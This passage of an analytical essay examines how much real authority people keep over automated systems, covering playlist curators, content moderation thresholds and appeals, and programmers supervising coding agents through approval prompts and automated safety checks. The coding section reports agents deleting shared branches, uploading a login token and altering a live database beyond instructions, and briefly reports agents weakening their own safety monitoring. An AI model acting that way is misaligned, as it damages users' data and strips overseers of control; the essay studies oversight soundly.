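Streaming services also employ people to pick songs, often former radio programmers or music journalists. *Playlists and the datafication of music formatting* finds that playlists can't, in practice, be neatly divided into those made by people and those made by machines. Spotify's curators put together the rap playlist RapCaviar by hand, for example, but a service can keep changing such a list in response to data about its listeners.

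Editors and algorithms often take turns. When a song joins Spotify's New Music Friday playlist, a curator chooses its position for the first week while software records how many people play, skip, finish or save it. One music promoter said Spotify relies heavily on its editors in the first week and mainly on its algorithms in the second.

A curator at Google Play Music guessed that his choices were 10% personal taste, 40% editorial and 50% algorithmic. He said he created about 30 playlists a month, updated about 50 a week, and changed those whose numbers were poor. He was free to choose the songs, but the company decided how to judge those choices, telling its curators at planning meetings to give the most weight to engagement, meaning how much people listened and interacted.

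After talking to a playlist creator, the journalist Liz Pelly concluded in 2017 that Spotify's curators responded to data so closely that they were practically just helping the machine along. That is close to a caretaker role. But another curator pointed out that curators can tell from the data that listeners are skipping a song, but not why or how to fix the playlist. People still have to interpret the numbers, and their freedom to do so probably varies a good deal between playlists.

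People also influence the selections in weeks when they are based on data. Spotify's personalised Discover Weekly playlist draws partly on music blogs and reviews, so critics' opinions affect it. The same promoter once ran a contest in which fans had to count how often an artist used a certain word in a new song. They played it repeatedly to get the answer, and the following week the software put the song on many other people's personal playlists.

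### Does the language of tending conceal power?

Seaver's critics think he takes his subjects too much at their word. Billesbach (2024), in *Tailors of taste*, objects that Seaver mostly limits his analysis to how they understand their own work and does not adequately compare their beliefs with the industry's commercial realities. Gillespie raised a similar worry with Seaver directly, asking whether these people need to see themselves as modest because their role is in fact powerful.

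Seaver answered that he didn't want to excuse the engineers, but that their influence on culture is uncertain and critics often exaggerate it. Research on whether recommendations trap people in narrow tastes has had mixed results. His answer is reasonable as an account of the effect on listeners, but weaker as an account of the engineers' authority, because an engineer may have complete control over a ranking and still fail to change anyone's taste.

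On 11 August 2016, in the same month as the Trending layoffs, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that each user was likely to find informative (Poynter, 2016). People in its Feed Quality Program rated the stories in their feeds from one to five, and Facebook used those ratings to build a new ranking signal. A week earlier, it had made clickbait less prominent, saying that readers wanted more "genuine" posts (Ingram, 2016, *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*).

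An invented example shows how much can depend on one setting in such a system. Suppose that a feed ranks posts by

score = predicted interest + w × predicted informativeness

where w is a weight that an engineer sets. A holiday photo scores 0.9 for interest and 0.1 for informativeness, and a news report scores 0.6 and 0.8. If w is 0.4, the photo wins by 0.94 to 0.92. If w is 0.5, the news report wins by 1.00 to 0.95. The engineer has never seen either post, but has changed their order for every user with similar predictions.

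The gardener's image is partly accurate, because nobody at Facebook could have known which posts would rise after 11 August. But people there decided that being informative should count, that ratings from one group of users would define it, and how much it should count relative to everything else. They also decided which kinds of post to push down. A caretaker, in the sense used here, makes few such decisions about what the system should do. The critics are therefore right that talk of tending can hide decisions, even if it is sincere.

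How much the metaphor hides depends on the speaker's job. Huang (2024) suggests that Seaver should have distinguished more between chief executives, engineers and product managers. The data gardener assessed output, and unless her assessments changed the system, she may have described her position quite accurately. Quirk ran the service and could have had it changed, so "park ranger" described him much less accurately.

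The two jobs can also change in opposite directions, as they did at Facebook. After August 2016, the people who checked Trending topics had less to decide, while the people who wrote the selection rules had more. An observer who interviewed only the first group would conclude that automation had turned editors into caretakers. Staff who decide whether posts break a platform's rules differ from both groups because they work from written policies and users can appeal their decisions.

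There is little public evidence about how recommendation teams divide this work in 2026. Companies have few reasons to let researchers in, and Seaver thought in 2023 that access had probably become harder since his fieldwork. The settings also matter more now because recommenders have spread. Seaver described early recommenders as a small feature in the corner of a site where people mostly found music in other ways. By 2023, he said, almost everything on the screen when someone opened Spotify was some kind of algorithmic recommendation.

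## Content moderators and automated enforcement

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules on matters such as violence, nudity and fraud. On the largest platforms, software now makes most removals. A moderator's power to overrule the software depends mainly on which posts it sends them and whether it has already acted on those posts.

### The path of a post

Platforms differ in the details, but a post typically goes through these steps:

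1. Software compares the upload with known illegal material, such as databases of child sexual abuse images.
2. A classifier, which is a program trained on past decisions, gives the post a score for each kind of violation. Ideally, about 90% of the posts that score 0.9 for nudity really do break the nudity rule.
3. The platform compares the score with two thresholds. Above the upper one, software removes the post. Between the two, the post goes into a queue for a moderator. Below the lower one, it stays up.
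4. A post that stays up may come back for review because users report it or because it becomes popular.
5. The moderator removes the post or leaves it up, and records which rule it broke.
6. The author can appeal, and someone looks at the post again.
7. The platform uses the moderators' answers to train the next classifier.

TikTok told British MPs in a letter that its AI systems check every upload and pass possible problems to people (*Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session*, 2025). Alistair Law, the company's public policy director for northern Europe, later told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that TikTok checks a video again when its views pass certain levels, and refers it to a person where appropriate (*Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026).

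A wrong decision can seriously harm the author. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, a first strike stops a channel from posting for a week, and a second stops it for two weeks. Three strikes within 90 days end the channel.

The last step gives moderators some influence over decisions they never see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. A reviewer who restores a post may therefore change how software treats similar posts later.

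But a platform gets these answers only for posts that reach a person. If software removes a post automatically, it may go unreviewed unless the author appeals, and if a post scores very low, it may go unreviewed unless users report it or it becomes popular. So the classifier gets the least correction where it is most confident. If moderators also tend to go along with the software, as people did in the experiments on automation bias, the new training data will contain some of the old classifier's mistakes.

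### What a threshold does to the job

Suppose that a platform receives 100,000 posts a day, and that its classifier scores them like this (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 1,000 | 980 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 850 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Under 0.50 | 96,000 | 400 |

Posts that score under 0.50 stay up. The platform can set the threshold for automatic removal at any of the three higher levels:

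| | Remove at 0.95 | Remove at 0.80 | Remove at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed automatically | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Acceptable posts among them | 20 | 170 | 870 |
| Posts sent to moderators | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 cuts the moderators' queue by a third, but it removes their easiest cases and leaves the ones the classifier is least sure about. If their employer still expects the same number of decisions per hour, their job becomes harder.

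The change also takes away some of the moderators' power to override. With the lower threshold, software removes the extra 150 acceptable posts before a moderator can decide to leave them up. A moderator then sees them only if the people who posted them appeal. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves the work from about level 5, where a person approves each action, to about level 8, where the computer acts and reports only if asked.

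At 0.50 the queue is empty, and moderators handle only appeals and reports. A platform that suddenly loses its moderators has to either remove the queued posts automatically or leave them all up. In this example, removing all 3,000 would take down 850 acceptable posts, while leaving them up would keep 2,150 that break the rules.

### YouTube in spring 2020

When the pandemic kept its reviewers at home, YouTube had to choose between removing too many videos and leaving more rule-breaking ones online. It chose to remove too many, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). April to June was the first full quarter in which YouTube relied more on automation, and its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reported the most removals of any quarter in the company's history. The total was 11.4 million videos, roughly twice as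 many as in the previous quarter.

YouTube's figures for appeals also changed sharply. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported the exact number of appeals, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reported the reinstatements, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported the removals for extremism.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
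|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |
| Removals for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so authors still appealed about 3% of removals. But an appeal was now twice as likely to succeed. A manager who watched only the appeal rate would have seen almost no change while the software was making many more mistakes.

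The number of mistaken removals is unknown. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, but the true error rate was probably higher, because many uploaders don't bother to appeal. If unappealed videos had been wrongly removed as often as appealed ones, half of all removals would have been mistakes, which is hard to believe.

The experiment was also imperfect. YouTube deliberately applied stricter automatic rules to extremism and child safety, so the missing reviewers don't account for the whole increase. Lockdowns must also have changed what people uploaded. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company stopped counting appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, but this would, if anything, make the rise in appeals look smaller. Even so, it is hard to explain why twice as many appeals succeeded unless software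 was removing more acceptable videos, as YouTube had warned it would.

YouTube went back to using more human reviewers in September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people. By the second quarter of 2022, removals had fallen to 4.4 million, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. The return of reviewers probably explains part of the fall, but other changes over those two years may also have contributed.

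Software was the first to flag 95% of the removed videos in spring 2020 and 93% in spring 2022, even though people had taken back many of the decisions in between. The figure is poor evidence of who decides what happens to a video, because it measures who finds the video.

### What Meta and TikTok have announced

In May 2025 Meta said it was relying more on AI to enforce its content rules (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years and depend less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators (Meta, 2026). AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would design, train and evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

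According to heise online, language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review by June 2026, and Meta planned to raise this to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same 50% figure, but its headline goes further than heise online's account supports, because the 90% in that account refers to review requests for some types of content, not to staff.

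Meta argues that its software moderates better than people do. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that, according to Meta, language models tested since March made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Meta also says that its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta ran these tests itself, and these relative figures don't show how often either side was wrong. If reviewers misjudged 10% of posts, software with 13% fewer errors would still misjudge 8.7%. A person could catch many of those mistakes if people and software tend to get different posts wrong.

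In August 2025, TikTok announced a plan to lay off London moderators, which put more than 400 jobs at risk. Law told MPs in March 2026 that the company had completed the cuts by the end of 2025. About a third of the affected roles were in a team that did work such as labelling data for AI, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Law said technical development had overtaken some of the labelling work. Other staff who left had trained teams to interpret TikTok's rules. Those who remained could concentrate on difficult cases and analysing trends, he said.

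AI took over only part of the work. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) quotes a letter in which Law credited "AI, third parties and specialist teams" with the expected improvements. TikTok was also concentrating the work in fewer places. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs affecting hundreds more workers in Ireland and Spain, while the platforms bet on AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. Some of the laid-off workers' tasks therefore passed to other people, who perhaps had less job security and less say.

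TikTok told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) that 80% of its removals were automated in October 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had risen to over 97% of 188 million videos, Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. The remaining 3% or so is still more than 5 million videos in three months.

TikTok says the change makes users safer. In November 2025 the MPs complained that the company had given them no data to support this, and Law later said it had shared some with Ofcom, the British regulator. He also said that moderators now had to review 76% less of the most graphic material. That is a serious argument for automatic removal, because moderators have to watch the videos they check.

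TikTok (2026) then sent the committee these global figures:

| | October to December 2024 | October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153 million | 175 million |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone had watched | 80.1% | 93% |
| Removed before a user reported them | 98.8% | 99.2% |

These are real gains in speed, but TikTok gave no figure for acceptable videos removed by mistake. A platform could improve every row by lowering its threshold for removal and taking down more acceptable videos. The letter's other figures are also hard to reconcile with Law's evidence. He said that users upload 100 million videos a day, or about 9 billion a quarter. The 175 million removals would be nearly 2% of that, but TikTok put violating videos at 0.5% of all published videos.

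### What moderators and unions say

Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators were its "front line" and protected the public from what the algorithms missed. She said she had to look at pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm, among other things, and would never let her children use the app. In *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'*, Carroll (2025) reports that an anonymous moderator at a protest outside TikTok's London office said most of his colleagues wouldn't let their children use it either. The moderator feared that the cuts would expose young people to more harmful videos.

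The Communication Workers Union's *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies “Union Busting” And “Putting Millions At Risk”* (2025) accused TikTok of cutting moderators' jobs to defeat a campaign for union recognition. Law answered that the proposals were "solely designed" to improve the speed and effectiveness of moderation. In 2024 John Chadfield, a union officer, had argued that the AI depended on exploited moderators in poorer countries. An open letter on the website of the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, asked MPs to look into legislation against replacing or offshoring human moderators.

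Some Meta employees complained that the company was introducing AI moderation too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejects these criticisms.

Dismissed workers and unions fighting layoffs have reasons to stress the danger, and the companies have reasons to play it down. Moderators know what reaches their queues, but they can't see how often the software is right about posts that never get there. Meta and TikTok can see both but have published little of this information.

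The moderators also don't talk like caretakers. Ouazar still described her job as protecting people, even though a machine handled most of the volume. But moderators never had much say over what the system should do, since other people wrote the policies and set the thresholds. Moderators decided individual cases, and automatic removal takes those decisions away. The staff TikTok has kept for difficult cases may well have more interesting work than before, but the only detailed description of that work comes from the company, and the public complaints are mostly about layoffs and safety.

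### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, guarantees that a person has some part in appeals. Article 20 requires platforms, except small firms, to let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge decisions to remove or hide a post, suspend an account or stop its income, or leave up something a user had reported. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

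Article 20 allows software to remove posts, so TikTok can automate 97% of its removals and still comply. The article does limit how far a platform can automate appeals. Meta cites appeals over disabled accounts as an example of work that people will keep doing, but in the EU it also needs staff to supervise the handling of complaints about individual posts.

Of the four conditions for usable override authority, the article helps most with noticing the need, because the user points out the disputed decision. Requiring qualified staff should help with judging whether an override is needed. But the word "solely" leaves it unclear how much more the law requires than a reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first and has twenty seconds to accept or reject it. The article requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way, but does not guarantee the reviewer enough time for each one. It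 also doesn't protect a reviewer whose manager thinks they reverse too many decisions.

### Does human review change the outcome?

Human review changed the outcome for the 161,000 videos that YouTube restored in spring 2020. The software's error rate is hard to infer from such figures, because appealed cases are not a random sample. People are more likely to appeal if they think the platform has treated them unfairly or if they earn money from their posts.

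In the invented example, the 0.80 threshold led to 2,000 automatic removals, of which 170, or 8.5%, were mistakes. Suppose that 30% of the authors whose posts were acceptable appeal, but only 3% of the others do:

170 × 0.30 = 51 justified appeals

1,830 × 0.03 ≈ 55 unjustified appeals

A reviewer who judged every appeal correctly would reverse 51 of 106 decisions, or 48%. That is close to YouTube's rate in spring 2020, although the software here is right more than nine times in ten. The other 119 mistakes would stand because nobody appealed. A low reversal rate would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers defer to it. To find out which, a platform could have moderators judge a random sample of automatic removals without seeing the software's decision.

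Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21 of the same law. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on in its first months. That figure includes cases that the user won by default, without anyone reviewing the content, because the platform had not supplied the post.

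These disputes are an even more selective sample than ordinary appeals, because few users will pursue a complaint that far. Still, they show that outside reviewers often disagree with a platform when they look at a contested post themselves. The reviewers' rulings are not binding, so the platform can still refuse to restore the post.

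## Programmers supervising coding agents

Content moderators have little say over how much a platform's software decides without them, but programmers who use a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and changes software) can often choose how much the agent decides without them by pressing two keys. Most public statistics on how programmers use this freedom come from Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

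### Three places to step in

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a web page load faster. The agent's AI model acts through tool calls, each of which reads or edits a file, searches the code, or runs a command. The model receives the result and chooses the next call. The agent might find that the page loads huge images, write code to shrink them, run the project's tests, fix whatever it broke, and stop after forty calls with a summary of its work.

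The programmer can overrule the agent at three points:

1. Before the work starts, the agent can present a plan, which the programmer accepts or sends back.
2. During the work, an approval prompt can show the programmer each command and wait for a yes or no.
3. Afterwards, the programmer can read the finished code and refuse to use it. Many teams collect changes in a pull request, a proposal that somebody has to accept before the new code joins the shared version.

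The programmer can also interrupt the agent at any moment, but only if they happen to be watching.

Reviewing finished work protects code quite well, because programmers keep old versions of their files and can undo a bad edit. But a review doesn't undo what a command has already done elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some accidents at the company. An agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. In other cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster or tried to alter a live database. A person can prevent such accidents only by refusing the command before it runs, which is what approval prompts are for.

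### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that programmers delegate more approvals to Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code at that time asked about each action by default, so part of the rise may just be users eventually changing the setting.

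But experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user interrupts it. Turns typically last about 45 seconds.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

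Anthropic thinks experienced users have found a better way to supervise. A new user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next command. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting give this view some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

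The same figures are also consistent with users supervising less. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns lets 91% run to the end, and if about a third of interruptions are corrections, they correct only 3% of turns. The rate per turn doesn't account for how long turns last. If experienced users' turns are 1.8 times as long, interrupting 9% of them means no more interruptions per minute of work than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. These averages also don't show that the people who switch off the approval prompts are the ones who interrupt. The extra interruptions could come from the many sessions in which experienced users still approve actions by hand.

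The fall in staff interventions is just as ambiguous, because the number of interventions depends both on how many problems arise and on how many the person notices. Suppose that each intervention deals with one problem, and that staff used to catch 90% of them (an invented figure):

August: 6 problems × 90% caught = 5.4 interventions

December, better agent: 3.7 problems × 90% caught ≈ 3.3 interventions

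December, less attentive staff: 6 problems × 55% caught = 3.3 interventions

The doubled success rate suggests that the agent did get better. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and it could have missed some of the problems that the staff missed.

People were also less involved in the harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because the software that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people cared less about the harder tasks, since approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds.

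The agent makes up for some of this by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions leave real decisions to a programmer who has been looking at something else. But the agent chooses which questions to ask, so if it misunderstands the task without realising, nobody gets the chance to correct it.

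The favourable reading is more convincing for the code an agent writes than for the commands it runs. Tests and later review can catch a bad edit that the programmer didn't see, but they come too late to stop a command that deletes somebody else's data while the programmer isn't watching.

### What people catch at an approval prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission to run a command. The company had earlier put the figure at 93%. Nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

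Programmers can approve 97% of commands and still be reviewing them carefully. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Anthropic also accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Plans offer a more telling comparison, because the same users rejected 39% of those that Claude Code showed them. A plan is in ordinary language, comes up once or twice in a task, and involves choices the programmer has opinions about, such as whether to shrink the images or load fewer of them. A command can be cryptic and carry out a step the programmer didn't know was needed, and dozens more will follow. Rejecting a plan is also often just a way to ask for changes. Still, users who reject that many plans are clearly deciding what the agent should do.

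To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check, in which another AI model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

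The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout. The testers' decline was predictable from the earlier complacency experiments.

The results suggest that human review added almost nothing as a backstop to the check. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. Using both would have caught 943 commands instead of the check's 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and software evidently tended to miss the same commands.

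### An example with 100,000 commands

Suppose that agents at a firm run 100,000 commands that would need approval, and that one in a thousand is dangerous. That rate is an assumption, but the detection rates are from the study:

| | Testers on average | Testers after 50 or more prompts | Automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 13.6% | about 5% | 89% |
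| Stopped | 14 | 5 | 89 |
| Carried out | 86 | 95 | 11 |

Few firms would knowingly pay for supervision like this. If each prompt takes five seconds, the firm's programmers spend 139 hours answering all of them, or about ten hours for every dangerous command they stop.

The check also blocks some harmless actions, 0.4% of them in an earlier evaluation on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, it would block about 400 safe commands here as well as the 89 dangerous ones. A false alarm does little harm if the agent finds another way to do the job, but a person who had to rule on every block would see about four false alarms for each real danger.

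The check lets through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the average tester, so a firm that responds by running eight times as many commands will have roughly as many accidents as before.

### How far to trust the study

Anthropic designed and paid for this study, and used it to justify a change that makes its product more attractive. Users at business customers that had adopted the automated check completed about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic therefore had good reason to want to remove the prompts, regardless of what the testers did.

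The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. A tester who approves the deletion of a database loses nothing, and may reasonably assume that a test environment contains nothing of value, while a programmer at work may lose months of colleagues' work. Automation bias has been harder to find in experts doing something like their real job, so programmers at work would probably catch more than 13.6%. They are unlikely to catch anything near 89%, though, given how many of them have turned the prompts off.

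Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the check. This supports the same conclusion, but users had chosen their own settings, people who approve by hand may be doing riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

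Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work, but no outsider tested the comparison with people. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which makes it more credible.

The study's main weakness is that it compares the check with people at their worst, answering a long run of prompts that are nearly all harmless. It doesn't test how well they would do if they saw only a few suspicious commands a day, each with an explanation of what it would affect. So although the result is strong evidence against asking people about everything, it is only weak evidence that they can't judge a command.

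### The new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It calls this setting auto mode. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and large organisations could delay the change while their administrators considered it. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option.

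In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the programmer can undo the edits. Most other actions go to the second AI model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders anything the first flags. When the check blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, approval prompts return.

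On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves most commands from level 5 to about level 7. The decisions now fall like this:

| Decision | With approval prompts | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What to build or fix | Programmer | Programmer |
| Whether to accept a plan | Programmer | Programmer |
| Which outside systems the agent may trust | Programmer, one command at a time | Programmer or administrator, in advance |
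| Whether an ordinary command may run | Programmer | Automated check |
| Whether a risky command may run | Programmer | Automated check, or the programmer if the agent asks |
| Whether to use the finished code | Programmer | Programmer |

Auto mode blocks some actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, even if the user requests them. The programmer can still get them done by leaving auto mode or running the command personally, unless the administrator has also restricted what the programmer may do.

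The programmer gives up a decision that the study suggests they were making badly and keeps the ones they take more seriously, which is a good trade for most work. But the check is weakest at judging what the programmer meant, which the programmer knows best. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of those cases, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the shared history of the code, and the person who made the request would know that at once.

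Anthropic therefore still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when a mistake could damage important live systems. It wrote that the earlier version of auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already checked every action carefully. The advice to review actions personally is sensible but demanding, because users have to recognise a dangerous job beforehand, switch modes, and then carefully read prompts they have got used to working without.

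An automated check also protects people only while it works. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found agents weakening their own safety monitoring.

### Managers, reviewers or caretakers?

Programmers who supervise agents mostly describe themselves as managers or reviewers. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, and many saw themselves increasingly as managers of AI agents. One estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it, and another expected to take responsibility for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". These roles don't resemble a caretaker's, since a manager chooses the work and answers for the result.

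Their habits at the time fit that description. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They kept high-level design and any decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the company. One security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented beginner would propose, and it took experience to see what was wrong with it.

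Some did sound like Lindstrom, the pilot who resented babysitting a control panel. One complained that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling", and someone who had programmed for 25 years called it the end of an era. Others found that they had enjoyed the results of programming more than the programming. The mood was probably better than Lindstrom's because these engineers chose what to hand over, whereas an airline pilot can't keep the interesting flights and give the autopilot the dull ones. On average, the engineers said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work that Claude helped them with, and one said they were less likely to use it on a task that seemed exciting.

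One engineer compared growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and later even for the daily commute. If the app suggests a change from the usual route, the engineer now takes it, assuming the app has compared all the options. This comes closest to the caretaker's attitude, because the engineer has stopped using their own judgement even about things they know well. Several colleagues worried about losing the programming skill they needed to check Claude's work.

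These accounts come from employees of the company that sells the agent, and their answers weren't anonymous. About half had responded to a general invitation, and the 53 people interviewed were the first to reply, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. The models have also improved greatly since then.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even outside technical jobs, employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They turned instead to "meta-work", the paper's term for building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the pipelines the agents work in.

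Meta-work, such as building monitoring tools, is much like a caretaker's upkeep. But the person who builds a monitoring tool decides what counts as a problem worth seeing, which can matter more than any single approval. Hiring managers at Anthropic also came to value autonomy and judgement more and technical expertise less, which suggests they expected new staff to do more than look after the machines.

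*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes the programmer's job as moving from prompting to operating. At the highest of its six levels, a manager agent takes tasks from a list, gives them to other agents, checks the results, and brings a person only the decisions it can't settle. The person practises "management by exception". How much authority the person keeps depends on who defines the exceptions. Programmers who set the goals and the conditions for calling a human have decided a good deal in advance, as a trader does by setting risk limits. A programmer who joins later and only answers the calls is much closer to a caretaker.

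Osmani also warns against accepting the agent's summary in place of a review. A reviewer who reads that all tests passed but doesn't look at the tests is relying on the agent to report its own mistakes. The programmer may have the same job title, and still approves the pull request and feels responsible for it, but can no longer judge it.

On the available figures, programmers still seem to make most decisions about what to do. Osmani reports that Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. By the definition used here, that makes the programmers operators with real authority over the system's aims rather than caretakers.

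But agents are starting to do more of the planning. Designing or planning code rose from 1% of Claude Code use inside Anthropic in February 2025 to 10% six months later. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If agents become better than people at planning too, programmers will have less reason to reject their plans, and may check those plans as little as they now check commands.

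### How much of the code people still steer

AI companies have probably gone furthest in handing work to agents, but their figures seem to conflict. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Also in October, Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but that about 88% of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute.

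These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a team makes ten changes of 100 lines each. In nine of them, a programmer tells the agent what to do and writes five lines of each, and the agent makes the tenth alone. AI has written 955 of the 1,000 lines, or 95.5%, but a person has steered 90% of the changes. Reported alone, each figure would give the opposite impression of who was in charge.

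Google's figure is more relevant to override because it measures human direction rather than typing. It implies that about 12% of changes went through without human direction. It doesn't measure the quality of that direction in the other 88%, since one vague instruction might count as much as an hour of careful correction.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that an AI that leads makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, while one that collaborates does not. By that definition, a person who supervises work led by Claude is much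 closer to being a caretaker than most of the programmers described so far. People still led or shared about three-quarters of the work in August.

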